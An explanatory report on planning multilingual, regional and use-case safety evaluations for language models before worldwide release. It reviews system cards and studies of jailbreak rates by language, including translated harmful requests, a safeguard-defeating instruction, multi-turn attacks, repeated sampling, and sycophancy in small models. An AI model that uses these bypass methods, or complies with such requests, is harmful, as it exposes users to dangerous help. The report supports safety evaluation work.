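# Choosing which languages, regions and use cases to evaluate before worldwide deployment

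## What has to be chosen, and what developers test now

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and carry out tasks in dozens of languages. A company that releases one worldwide cannot foresee everything people will ask of it. Developers therefore run safety evaluations before a release, in which they send the model prepared requests and a person or a second model grades the responses for harm. Each request is written in a particular language, assumes a particular country's laws and institutions, and imitates a particular purpose, so developers who choose the requests are also choosing whose use of the model to check.

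Developers have to choose which contexts to evaluate, where a context is a combination of one language, one region and one use case. A pregnant woman in northern Nigeria who asks in Hausa about a medicine is in a different context from a student in Lyon who wants help in French with an essay. Language alone does not determine what a good response is. Users in Brazil and Portugal may type the same sentence about a relative who has taken an overdose, but a good response gives the emergency number 192 in Brazil and 112 in Portugal.

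### What a test measures

The simplest safety evaluation is single-turn, meaning it grades one response to one request. A multi-turn evaluation covers a whole conversation, in which a user may gradually reveal a harmful purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on how it tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes how the company builds multi-turn tests. Anthropic's policy experts specify a fictional user's persona, objectives and tactics. An older Claude model plays that user in a conversation with the model being tested, and a grader scores the conversation using a rubric for the risk in question. Results from the two formats can differ widely, as they do for Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm, so an evaluation plan has to state which format it uses in which language.

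The failure rate is the share of test cases in which a grader judges the model's response harmful or wrong. Anthropic publishes the complement, which it calls the harmless response rate, so a harmless rate of 94.67% is a failure rate of 5.33%. Both rates depend on the grading rule. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, then gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly and flagged many such responses, including ones that discouraged drug use. A looser rule would have given the same model a lower failure rate. This matters when comparing languages, because graders have to apply the rule the same way to Korean responses as to English ones.

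Developers also count over-refusals, where the model declines a harmless request. They need both counts because a model that refused every request in Hausa would score perfectly on the harmful ones but be useless to Hausa speakers.

A language's resource level is the amount of text and data that exists in it, which researchers often measure by the language's share of crawled web pages. Anthropic gives French and German as examples of high-resource languages, and Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa as examples of low-resource ones. Resource level is a poor guide to the number of speakers. Yoruba has more speakers than Dutch but far less text on the web.

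A weakness in one language creates two risks that call for different tests. Ordinary-use risk is harm to people who use the model in good faith in their own language, and it grows with the number of such users. Deliberate-misuse risk comes from people who can pick whichever language has the weakest safeguards. If a language has only 200,000 speakers, that limits the ordinary-use risk but does very little to limit deliberate misuse, because anyone with a translation tool can write in it.

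### Why nobody tests every context

Take an invented assistant that its developer offers in 51 languages and 60 countries. Suppose the developer distinguishes 20 uses, such as medical questions, schoolwork and news about elections, and wants 300 prompts for each context. Three hundred is not extravagant: if the model passes all of them, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 1%. The multiplication then runs:

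51 languages × 60 countries × 20 uses = 61,200 contexts

61,200 contexts × 300 prompts = 18,360,000 test cases

At one minute per response, reading the results would take 306,000 hours, or about 170 people working for a year.

Many of these combinations have few or no users, such as Icelandic in Paraguay. If each language is in real use in three of the sixty countries, the total falls to 3,060 contexts and 918,000 test cases, which would still take 15,300 hours to read for one version of one model. New versions also come out quickly. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next Fable model on November 9.

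Automating the tests would still leave developers short of competent human reviewers. One model can write and translate the prompts, and another can grade the responses. At an assumed price of one cent per case, all 18 million cases would cost about $184,000, which a large developer could easily pay. But someone who knows the language and the place has to confirm that a translated prompt resembles what people there would write, and that the grading model recognises harmful responses in Hausa or Khmer. If human reviewers checked one case in a hundred, they would see three cases per context, too few to tell whether the automatic grader works there. The developer therefore still has to decide which contexts they should check.

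### What Anthropic tests

According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, the company tests single-turn requests in 16 policy areas (kinds of harm such as violent extremism or child abuse) and in seven languages. Its knowledge tests cover many more languages.

| Test | What it measures | Languages | How Anthropic reports the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn harmful requests | Whether the model assists with harm | 7: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Russian | One overall rate for all seven |
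| Single-turn benign requests | Over-refusal | The same 7 | One overall rate for all seven |
| Multi-turn conversations | Whether the model behaves appropriately throughout | None named in the account of the method | One rate per risk area |
| Global MMLU | Knowledge, with exam questions | 42 | One average |
| MILU | Knowledge grounded in Indian culture | 11: ten Indic languages and English | One average |

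The seven languages used in the safety tests have many speakers and use six writing systems, but they make up 14% of the assistant's 51 languages. None is native to sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia, and none is among Anthropic's examples of low-resource languages. Of the ten Indic languages in MILU, the knowledge test, only Hindi is also in the safety tests. Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, each with tens of millions of speakers, are not. Anthropic lists the seven languages beside its results but doesn't explain there why it chose them.

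A single pooled rate can hide a much higher failure rate in one language. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places ahead of the user's message), Fable 5.1 had a failure rate of 5.33% across all seven languages. If each language supplied the same number of prompts and six of them had failure rates of 3%, the seventh would have a rate of about 19%. This calculation is not evidence that any language did so badly, but a reader who has only the pooled rate cannot rule it out.

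On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, the same model ran with a system prompt and had a pooled failure rate of 0.47%. Under the same assumption of equal shares, even if every failure had occurred in one language, that language's rate could not exceed 3.3%. The published result is therefore fairly reassuring about single requests in the seven tested languages on that site. It does not apply to Swahili or Vietnamese, or to a health service or school that builds its own product on the bare model and writes its own instructions. Many of the world's contexts will be of that last type.

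Anthropic's commentary on its single-turn results breaks them down by topic. Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below the earlier Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic traces most of the drop to requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card likewise attributes a slight decline mainly to illegal substances. Anthropic has also compared languages at least once. *Section 8*, part of an online digest of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, records "minimal differences" across seven tested languages, which counts against the 19% scenario above. But the same digest reports that Mythos Preview had an overall harmless rate of 97.84% while failing on more than a quarter of the requests about controlled substances. A good average could hide poor results in one language in the same way.

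Knowledge tests cannot make up for the safety tests' narrower language coverage. Global MMLU extends an English exam benchmark to 42 languages, and Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on it. Knowledge tests cover six times as many languages as the safety tests, probably because exam questions have right answers that a program can mark in any language. But a model may answer pharmacology questions correctly in Yoruba and still respond badly to a Yoruba speaker in distress. The average can also hide a weak language, even more than the pooled failure rate can, because it covers more languages. If one of the 42 scored 34 points below the rest, the average would drop by only 0.8 points. Anthropic states in the card that "output quality varies by language."

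### What OpenAI tests

For the main safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI instead used Production Benchmarks, which are sets of conversations that represent difficult examples from real use of its products. It selected cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The tests measure the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. To test for factual errors, OpenAI draws on ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a mistake.

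This method helps developers choose contexts because real conversations come with the combinations of language, place and purpose that people use, so nobody at the company has to imagine them. But a sample that follows traffic favors common languages, a bias that a developer would need to correct. A language with one conversation in ten thousand supplies about one test in ten thousand, and a language the company has only just begun to support supplies none. Selecting for known failures adds a second filter, because someone or something must first have noticed that the response was bad. Failures are least likely to enter the test set in languages that graders read poorly or whose speakers seldom flag errors. An outsider judging such a benchmark should ask what mix of languages it contains and how the company drew the sample.

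OpenAI also simulates long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, using an adversarial artificial user that adapts its messages to the model's replies. The results aren't comparable to Anthropic's multi-turn figures, because OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, whereas Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. If 98% of the model's messages are safe and failures are independent, only about 82% of conversations with ten model messages are free of failure. Anyone comparing two developers' coverage of a language therefore has to check what each one counted.

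Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes replaying more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with the new model to see how often it misbehaved. The company cautions that the results bear mainly on internal use, since outside users differ from staff. The same caution applies across languages and countries, because a failure rate describes the population of requests that the testers drew from, and extending it to other users requires further argument.

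### Benchmarks and research outside the companies

Developers could use tests that others have built. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages. That is about a fifth to two fifths of the languages for the assistant with 51. Combining several benchmarks adds little coverage if they all cover the same well-resourced languages.

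*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis, Fadaee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 at the main conferences on language technology, and found that academic research also centred on English and that the gap was growing. Even other languages with plentiful data received little attention. Researchers rarely studied a language other than English on its own, and papers about English often did not clearly document which language they had studied. The review stops at 2024 and counts publications, so it cannot show what companies test in private. But it suggests that a developer who looks for a ready-made safety test in a smaller language will often find none and will have to pay for one.

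### The questions a testing plan has to answer

A developer with a limited budget needs to answer eight questions in the right order. For example, if it divides the budget before listing the contexts, the money will go to whichever ones happened to come to mind.

1. Where do failures concentrate? Evidence about languages, regions and uses shows where a test is likely to find something.
2. Which contexts exist, and how much is at stake in each? The developer needs a concrete list, called a sampling frame, because it cannot draw a context that is not on the list. Each entry then needs a score for the number of people it contains and the harm they could suffer.
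3. Which languages can stand for others? Nobody will test all 51 to the same depth, so the developer has to group them and decide how deeply to test each group.
4. How many test cases should each chosen context get? Three hundred prompts in one language may teach more than ten prompts in each of thirty, or less, depending on what the developer wants to know.
5. Who writes the prompts and judges the responses? Much of the knowledge of what counts as dangerous in a place belongs to people who live there and do not work for the developer.
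6. Which events should bring extra tests? An election can turn a quiet context into an urgent one within weeks.
7. Did each test work in its language? A bad translation or an unreliable grader can produce a low failure rate by accident.
8. What will the developer release, and where, if a result is poor or missing? The plan should fix this before the results come in, along with what the company will tell the public and what the law obliges it to report.

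## Which languages show more failures

Researchers commonly expect models to be less safe in languages with fewer resources. Evidence from 2026 supports this for small models that anyone can download, but it is mixed for commercial models, some of which are least safe in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found a "persistent multilingual safety gap". Because that gap differs between models, a developer can't rely on testing the languages with the smallest share of web text first.

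### The findings of 2023

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts languages into three tiers by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages: high-resource (more than 1%), medium-resource (between 0.1% and 1%) and low-resource (less than 0.1%). Native speakers translated 315 harmful English requests into nine languages, and the researchers sent them all to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and to GPT-4.

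| Language | Tier | Failure rate, GPT-3.5 | Failure rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (reference) | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Chinese | High | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Italian | High | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Vietnamese | High | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Arabic | Medium | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Korean | Medium | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Thai | Medium | 18.1% | 5.1% |
| Bengali | Low | 28.3% | 12.7% |
| Swahili | Low | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| Javanese | Low | 8.6% | 11.4% |

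On average, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. GPT-3.5's failure rate rose from 4.3% in high-resource languages to 14.9% in low-resource ones, and GPT-4's rose from 3.6% to 10.2%, hence the often repeated claim that low-resource languages are about three times as risky. The pattern is less consistent across individual languages. GPT-3.5 did no worse in Swahili (low-resource) than in Vietnamese (high-resource), and much better than in Thai (medium-resource). Without Bengali, its low-resource average falls to 8.3%, below the medium-resource average of 11.3%. GPT-4 came closer to the expected order, since it failed more often in each of the three low-resource languages than in any of the others.

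The pattern largely disappeared when Deng and colleagues added a widely shared instruction meant to defeat safeguards. GPT-3.5 then failed on 72.1% of requests in English, 81.9% in high-resource languages and 79.4% in low-resource ones. So even in 2023, a language's tier helped predict failures when people asked plainly in their own language, but was little help when they used a ready-made attack.

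Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found that translating 520 harmful requests into low-resource languages raised GPT-4's failure rate from under 1% to 79%. Lemofouet and colleagues repeat the figure, as does *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a study of automated moderation. But the 79% includes every request that drew a harmful response in at least one of four languages. The rate was 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. The combined figure is the right one for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can try all four languages. For a Guarani speaker the relevant figure is 16%, slightly above the 13% for Bengali, which Yong and colleagues put in the middle tier.

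About two thirds of GPT-4's responses in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because the model identified the language or translated the request instead of answering it. Yong and colleagues included those responses in the total. Without them, the failure rate would have been 86% in Hmong, 76% in Zulu, 49% in Scots Gaelic and 47% in Guarani, making Hmong the worst language instead of Zulu. A model may look safe in a language because it cannot write it, and that apparent safety will disappear as the model improves.

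### Later tests of commercial models

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. Each of the four African languages makes up less than 0.01% of Common Crawl. Single translated requests seldom drew a harmful response. Only DeepSeek-V3's harmful response rate exceeded 10%, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the effect of language on harmful responses was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

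Marx and Dunaiski present this as a steep fall since 2023, citing a rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili. That figure comes from the test where Deng and colleagues added the instruction meant to defeat safeguards. On plain translated requests, the kind Marx and Dunaiski sent, GPT-3.5's rate in Swahili was 7.9%, so it could not have fallen far. The contrast with GPT-4's 53% in Zulu is better evidence of progress, though the two teams used different requests.

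Harmful-response rates were much higher in conversations of several turns. Depending on the model, they ranged from 52.7% to 83.6% in English, 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans and 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili. English was no safer than Kiswahili in these conversations, and for most models the Afrikaans rate was close to the English rate. Afrikaans and Kiswahili have the same share of Common Crawl, so resource level cannot explain the difference between them.

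There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the requests whose machine translations scored well, which left 47 single requests and 55 conversations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's multi-turn rates in English, Afrikaans and Kiswahili correspond to 29, 33 and 23 of the 55 conversations. The 95% intervals for English (about 40% to 65%) and Kiswahili (about 30% to 55%) overlap widely. The conversations also came from a collection of attacks that had already succeeded in English, which tends to raise the English rate. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are several generations old.

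The lower success rates of automated conversations in isiXhosa and isiZulu probably reflect poor translation. When native speakers took over the conversations, the average success rate rose from 49.1% to 61.7% in isiZulu and from 45.7% to 58.0% in isiXhosa. Success rates also depended heavily on who was typing, ranging from 29% to 79% among individual isiZulu speakers.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested newer models on 670 requests in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got the maximum safety score of 1.00 in English and across all four languages. The other 12 models scored on average 0.03 lower across all four than in English alone. Because English makes up a quarter of the combined set, the gap between English and the other three languages is a third larger than the published one. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall,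 which implies a score of about 0.49 in the other three. Two DeepSeek models and GPT-4o did slightly better on the combined set than in English. The perfect scores are consistent with the "minimal differences" that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, but they cannot be used to identify either model's weakest language.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model may fail on a harmful request in Bengali because it is unsafe in every language, because it is weak in Bengali, because the request is hard to handle safely in any language, or because only the Bengali version of the request causes trouble. A failure rate combines all four causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated them with item response theory, a family of statistical models that testing experts use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty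 of exam questions together.

They reused the 315 requests of Deng and colleagues in all ten languages. They took 16 commercial models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) and ran most of them at four settings that control how much the responses vary. That made 61 configurations, and each of them answered every request ten times:

61 configurations × 315 requests × 10 languages × 10 responses = 1,921,500 responses

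GPT-5.2 graded the responses. On a sample of 300, its division into safe and unsafe matched one human reviewer's 93% of the time and another's 97%. Zhang and colleagues then fitted this formula for the probability of a safe response:

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers give probabilities near 100%, and large negative numbers give probabilities near 0%. In the square brackets, the first two terms describe the model, and the three terms after the minus sign describe the difficulty it faces.

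| Term | Meaning | Varies with |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general safety robustness | Model |
| δ | How much more or less robust the model is in this language than in English | Model and language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Request |
| γ | How much harder the language is for all models and requests | Language |
| τ | How much harder this particular request becomes in this language | Request and language |
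| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a robustness of 2, a request has a hardness of 0.5 and α is 1. The total in brackets is then 1.5 in English, and the model responds safely 82% of the time. In another language that is harder for every model by 0.3, and in which this model is weaker by a further 0.2, the total is 1.0 and the probability of a safe response is 73%. If the request also becomes harder by 2 in that language, the total is −1.0 and the probability is 27%. Both cases would raise the failure rate for the language, but the first calls for better safety training in that language generally, and the second for a close look at one request and its translation.

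The data alone cannot determine all these terms, because raising γ for a language by one and lowering every τ in that language by one would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ values close to zero. For the other requests, they assumed that most τ values are near zero and a few are large. They acknowledge that their method of selecting the 40 is a rule of thumb. In simulations that imitated their data, it did better than random choice but still included some requests that behaved differently across languages.

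English had the highest failure rate of all ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. English was not the worst language in any GPT or Gemini configuration, and GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. Across the Grok configurations, the failure rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali.

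Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the low-resource requests. They found signs of incomprehension in about 2% of its responses, and when they excluded these, no language's rate changed by as much as one percentage point. They also refitted the statistical model with each of the other nine languages as the reference instead of English, and English remained the worst language for 19 to 22 configurations.

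The count of 22 is somewhat inflated because it includes multiple configurations of the same model. All four DeepSeek configurations are one model, which had an overall failure rate of only about 3%, so its reversal involves small differences. With each model counted once, English was worst in six of 16. Grok has the clearest case for a real reversal because its gap is large, but nobody has explained the reversal. The requests may have been more potent in their original language. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely because they found the reversal again in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a second set of translated requests. But the second 22 included eight GPT configurations that had not shown the reversal before, and eight fewer from Grok. The reversal is therefore common, but which models show it depends partly on the test.

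In the same data, the gaps tied to particular requests were most widespread in Javanese and Swahili. Of the requests outside the 40, 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than the language's general difficulty would predict. The share was 17% to 27% in the other seven languages, including Bengali, which is also low-resource. The language and the type of harm together accounted for only 8% of the variation in these gaps. Most of the variation came from individual requests, so a tester who knows only that a request is about weapons and in Swahili can predict little about whether it will be harder than expected for that language.

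Responses in low-resource languages were also less consistent. When a configuration answered the same request ten times, it gave a mixture of safe and unsafe responses more often in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in English. If a model fails on a request three times in ten, a tester who sends it once has a 70% chance of recording a pass, but a person who sends it ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one harmful response. Testing each request once can estimate the average failure rate, but it will miss many requests that a persistent user could exploit.

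### Small open models still follow the old pattern

Support for the belief is strongest in small open models, which anyone can download and run. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. Sycophancy is a risk in ordinary use because a user may state a dangerous belief in good faith and come away more confident in it.

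Shah and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 38 languages and on 33 topics. For each prompt, they prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that refused or disagreed, then calculated which one each model was more likely to produce, adjusting for length. They did this instead of having the models write their own replies because a small model may write nonsense in a language like Lao. The five languages in their lowest tier, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, are almost absent from the data usually used to train models to follow instructions.

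| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models agreed with users most often in the lowest tier. The increase was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones. Qwen's increase was 19.8 percentage points on topics such as illegal activity and 18.2 points on those such as technology.

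The languages a developer trained a model on are a better guide to where it will fail than the resource tier, which reflects how much text exists on the web. Sarvam-M, which was built for Indian languages, was no more sycophantic in the low-resource tier, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, than in the high-resource one. It was almost three times as sycophantic in languages outside its training. Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern in SeaLLM-v2, a model tuned for South-East Asian languages, which failed on 6.0% of requests in Javanese but 30.5% in Swahili. Studies also assign the same language to different tiers. Yong and colleagues class Hindi as high-resource, Deng and colleagues as medium-resource, and Shah and colleagues as low-resource.

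The sycophancy study is limited because a model that assigns a higher probability to a prewritten reply that agrees with the user might still write something else on its own, and because results from a small open model are weak evidence about a large commercial one. Shah and colleagues argue that training coverage matters and model size does not, but their largest model has only 24 billion parameters. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think size matters, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama kept more of its fluency and general knowledge after multilingual safety training than the 8-billion-parameter version did.

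Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found the same downward slope when they let three small models write their own responses. On average the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. But the order of the low-resource languages changed from model to model, as these refusal rates for harmful requests show:

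| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9% | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 72.7% | 9.8% |
| Burmese | 29.5% | 54.9% | 40.2% |
| Khmer | 31.1% | 74.3% | 44.8% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% | 67.0% | 40.9% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% | 66.6% | 20.8% |

Of the six languages, Swahili was the safest for Gemma and the second least safe for Qwen. Qwen did best in Yoruba, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless requests in that language, so its Yoruba result reflects indiscriminate refusal more than an ability to recognize harmful requests. A tester who relied on Gemma's results would have focused on Burmese and missed Qwen's near-total failure in Amharic.

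### Why safeguards weaken

Developers do most safety training in English, and the review by Lemofouet and colleagues lists several reasons why it carries over badly to other languages. Models see little text in many languages, few native speakers have rated responses in them, and the internal patterns that lead to refusal transfer poorly. Safety filters that run alongside a model have a related weakness. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes two filters, one covering 17 languages and the other 119, whose multilingual training data were mostly machine-translated from English examples.

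Shah and colleagues also offer a technical explanation based on how models split text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. An English word usually needs one or two tokens, while a Khmer word may need many, and the researchers suggest that a model then connects the text less reliably to what it learned about refusing. In models such as Mistral and Qwen, languages with more tokens per word did show more sycophancy. Shah and colleagues call this link causal, but it is a correlation. Languages that need many tokens per word generally also have little training data, and the study cannot fully separate the two.

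Aziz and colleagues tested whether small models fail to recognise harm in low-resource languages or recognise it but fail to refuse. A model represents each request internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones in ten high-resource languages, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents harmfulness. They scored requests in low-resource languages by how far their activations lay along that direction. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 85% of the time, including in languages where the model rarely refused. Harmful requests in low-resource languages still scored lower than those in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses.

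If that account is right, strengthening the signal should restore refusals. Aziz and colleagues strengthened it for requests that a small classifier, adjusted with 64 examples per language, flagged as harmful. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless ones from 9.8% to 12.7%. In Gemma, nearly all the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had missed, but in Qwen, about two thirds were requests that the classifier had caught and the model answered anyway.

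Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found a less hopeful result for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests reappeared in each language. The share was about 27% for Swahili in Llama and under 10% for every other combination of language and model. In several cases, including Swahili in Qwen 2.5, it was slightly negative.

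The two studies agree in part. A signal can shrink to a tenth of its English size and still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. A negative signal cannot, so the studies conflict on Swahili in Qwen. This may be because they used different requests, or because one started from English alone and the other from ten languages. Oppong and colleagues also measured only the activations, not whether the models refused. For now, "recognises harm but doesn't act" is a good explanation of many failures in a few small models, but nobody has shown that it holds for the large commercial ones. It would also explain how a model can do well on a knowledge test such as Global MMLU in a language where its safeguards are weak.

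### What a tester may assume, and what to measure

Testers can safely assume that a failure rate measured in English does not hold in other languages. They can also reasonably expect a small open model to do worst in languages that are nearly absent from its training data. Developers know what they trained on and should rely on that rather than on a language's share of the web. Outsiders usually have only web share. They can use it to suspect more failures in a language like Lao, but they should not read much into the difference between a language with 0.05% of the web and one with 0.5%.

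This expectation should be much weaker for large commercial models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no gap on *AIR-BENCH Live*, but they were tested in only four languages. The commercial models that Zhang and colleagues tested were mostly the smaller, cheaper versions, and none of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The strongest current models may be equally safe in Amharic and English, but Amharic is still worth testing because these studies don't settle the question.

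Evaluators need to measure whether each model is safer in English than in other languages, and by how much. Grok 4 models did worst in English in the study by Zhang and colleagues, while the later Grok 4.3 had the same score in English and across four languages on *AIR-BENCH Live*. DeepSeek-V3 was safest in English when Marx and Dunaiski sent it single requests, but a DeepSeek model was least safe in English on the larger set from which those requests came. Evaluators also need to measure how low-resource languages rank and how results differ between single requests and conversations.

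Safety measurements also become out of date when somebody changes the model. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that further training on harmless text affected safety differently depending on the model and the language of the text, with larger changes in small models. A hospital that adapts an open model to Hausa medical records should therefore repeat the safety tests in Hausa and in the other languages its patients use.

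A tester worried about deliberate misuse needs to look for the worst language, not the average of a tier, and send each request several times. For ordinary use, the tester needs a reliable failure rate for each language people use with the model, and can partly predict the results in some languages from those in others if all the results come from the same model.

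## Which regions and uses show more failures

Models also fail more often on requests that concern certain places or serve certain purposes, even if the language stays the same. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote a set of harmful English requests to involve African towns, schools and officials, while keeping them in English. The average failure rate across nine models rose from 5.8% to 17.0%. Purpose matters too. A model that responds safely to nearly all individual messages about suicide may still respond badly in many long conversations on the subject. There is less evidence on place and purpose than on language, and hardly any on the two together.

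### How a place changes what is harmful

Local law can make an ordinary response dangerous. A model can help a user in Canada write an insulting joke about the prime minister with little risk, but a user in Turkey who posts a similar joke about the president risks prison. Advice to contact an institution can also be dangerous for some users. A traveller who has lost a passport should contact their embassy, but a political asylum seeker who does so may risk persecution or arrest. This example comes from *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a study from the software company Mozilla.ai that draws on projects by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani. Models also give wrong answers about voting because the right answer depends on local electoral rules.

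Idiom and the history between groups can change the meaning of a word. If a model writes a speech that calls people in a neighbouring village cockroaches, the speech is merely rude in most countries but much worse in Rwanda, where broadcasters used that word for the Tutsi during the 1994 genocide.

Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, built this distinction into a dataset described in *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024). Paid native speakers of eight languages (English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino) wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful responses. They labelled each harm "global" if people across the world would recognise it, or "local" if it depended on a particular culture or history. Bomb-making instructions are a global harm, and the Rwandan insult is a local one. The labels are judgments, and someone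 who has lived in only one country may misjudge what people elsewhere would recognise.

Developers can look for global harms by translating an English test, although Peppin and colleagues warn that a translated prompt may lose its harmful intent or become meaningless. A translated test also misses any local harms that weren't in the English version. Knowledge tests have the same limitation. In MMLU, the English original of Global MMLU, 28% of the questions require specific knowledge of Western culture. To find local harms, a developer needs people who know the place, such as the participants from nine Asian countries whom Singapore recruited to probe models for bias. This work may also help reduce global harms, because Cohere's researchers found that training a model on local harms made it better at avoiding global ones.

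### Harmful requests in an African setting

Most comparisons between languages either change the setting along with the language or leave every request in an American setting. Akinode and colleagues varied language and setting separately. They started from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful and 100 harmless English requests. Two native speakers of African languages adapted the harmful requests to African settings. For example, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams became one about how schools cheat in Uganda's national exams. Translators then translated both versions into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa.

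GPT-4.1 classified each response as harmful, refused or "deflected", meaning the tested model neither helped nor refused, usually because it had misunderstood the request. The table gives the share of harmful responses. The figures for African languages are averages over the six languages in which the researchers tested all nine models, so they leave out isiXhosa.

| Model | English, original | English, African setting | African languages, original | African languages, African setting |
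|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 23% | 15.7% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 7% | 3.2% | 11.8% |
| Grok 3 | 26% | 34% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 20% | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 17% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 8% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 11% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 21% | 19.0% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 12% | 18.0% | 19.0% |
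| Average | 5.8% | 17.0% | 15.3% | 20.5% |

All nine models did worse in English when the setting was African. On average, changing only the setting raised the failure rate by 11.2 percentage points, and changing only the language raised it by 9.5. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, the setting made more difference than the language. Opus 4.8 got the maximum score in all four languages on *AIR-BENCH Live*, but it gave harmful responses to 11 of the 100 English requests with an African setting.

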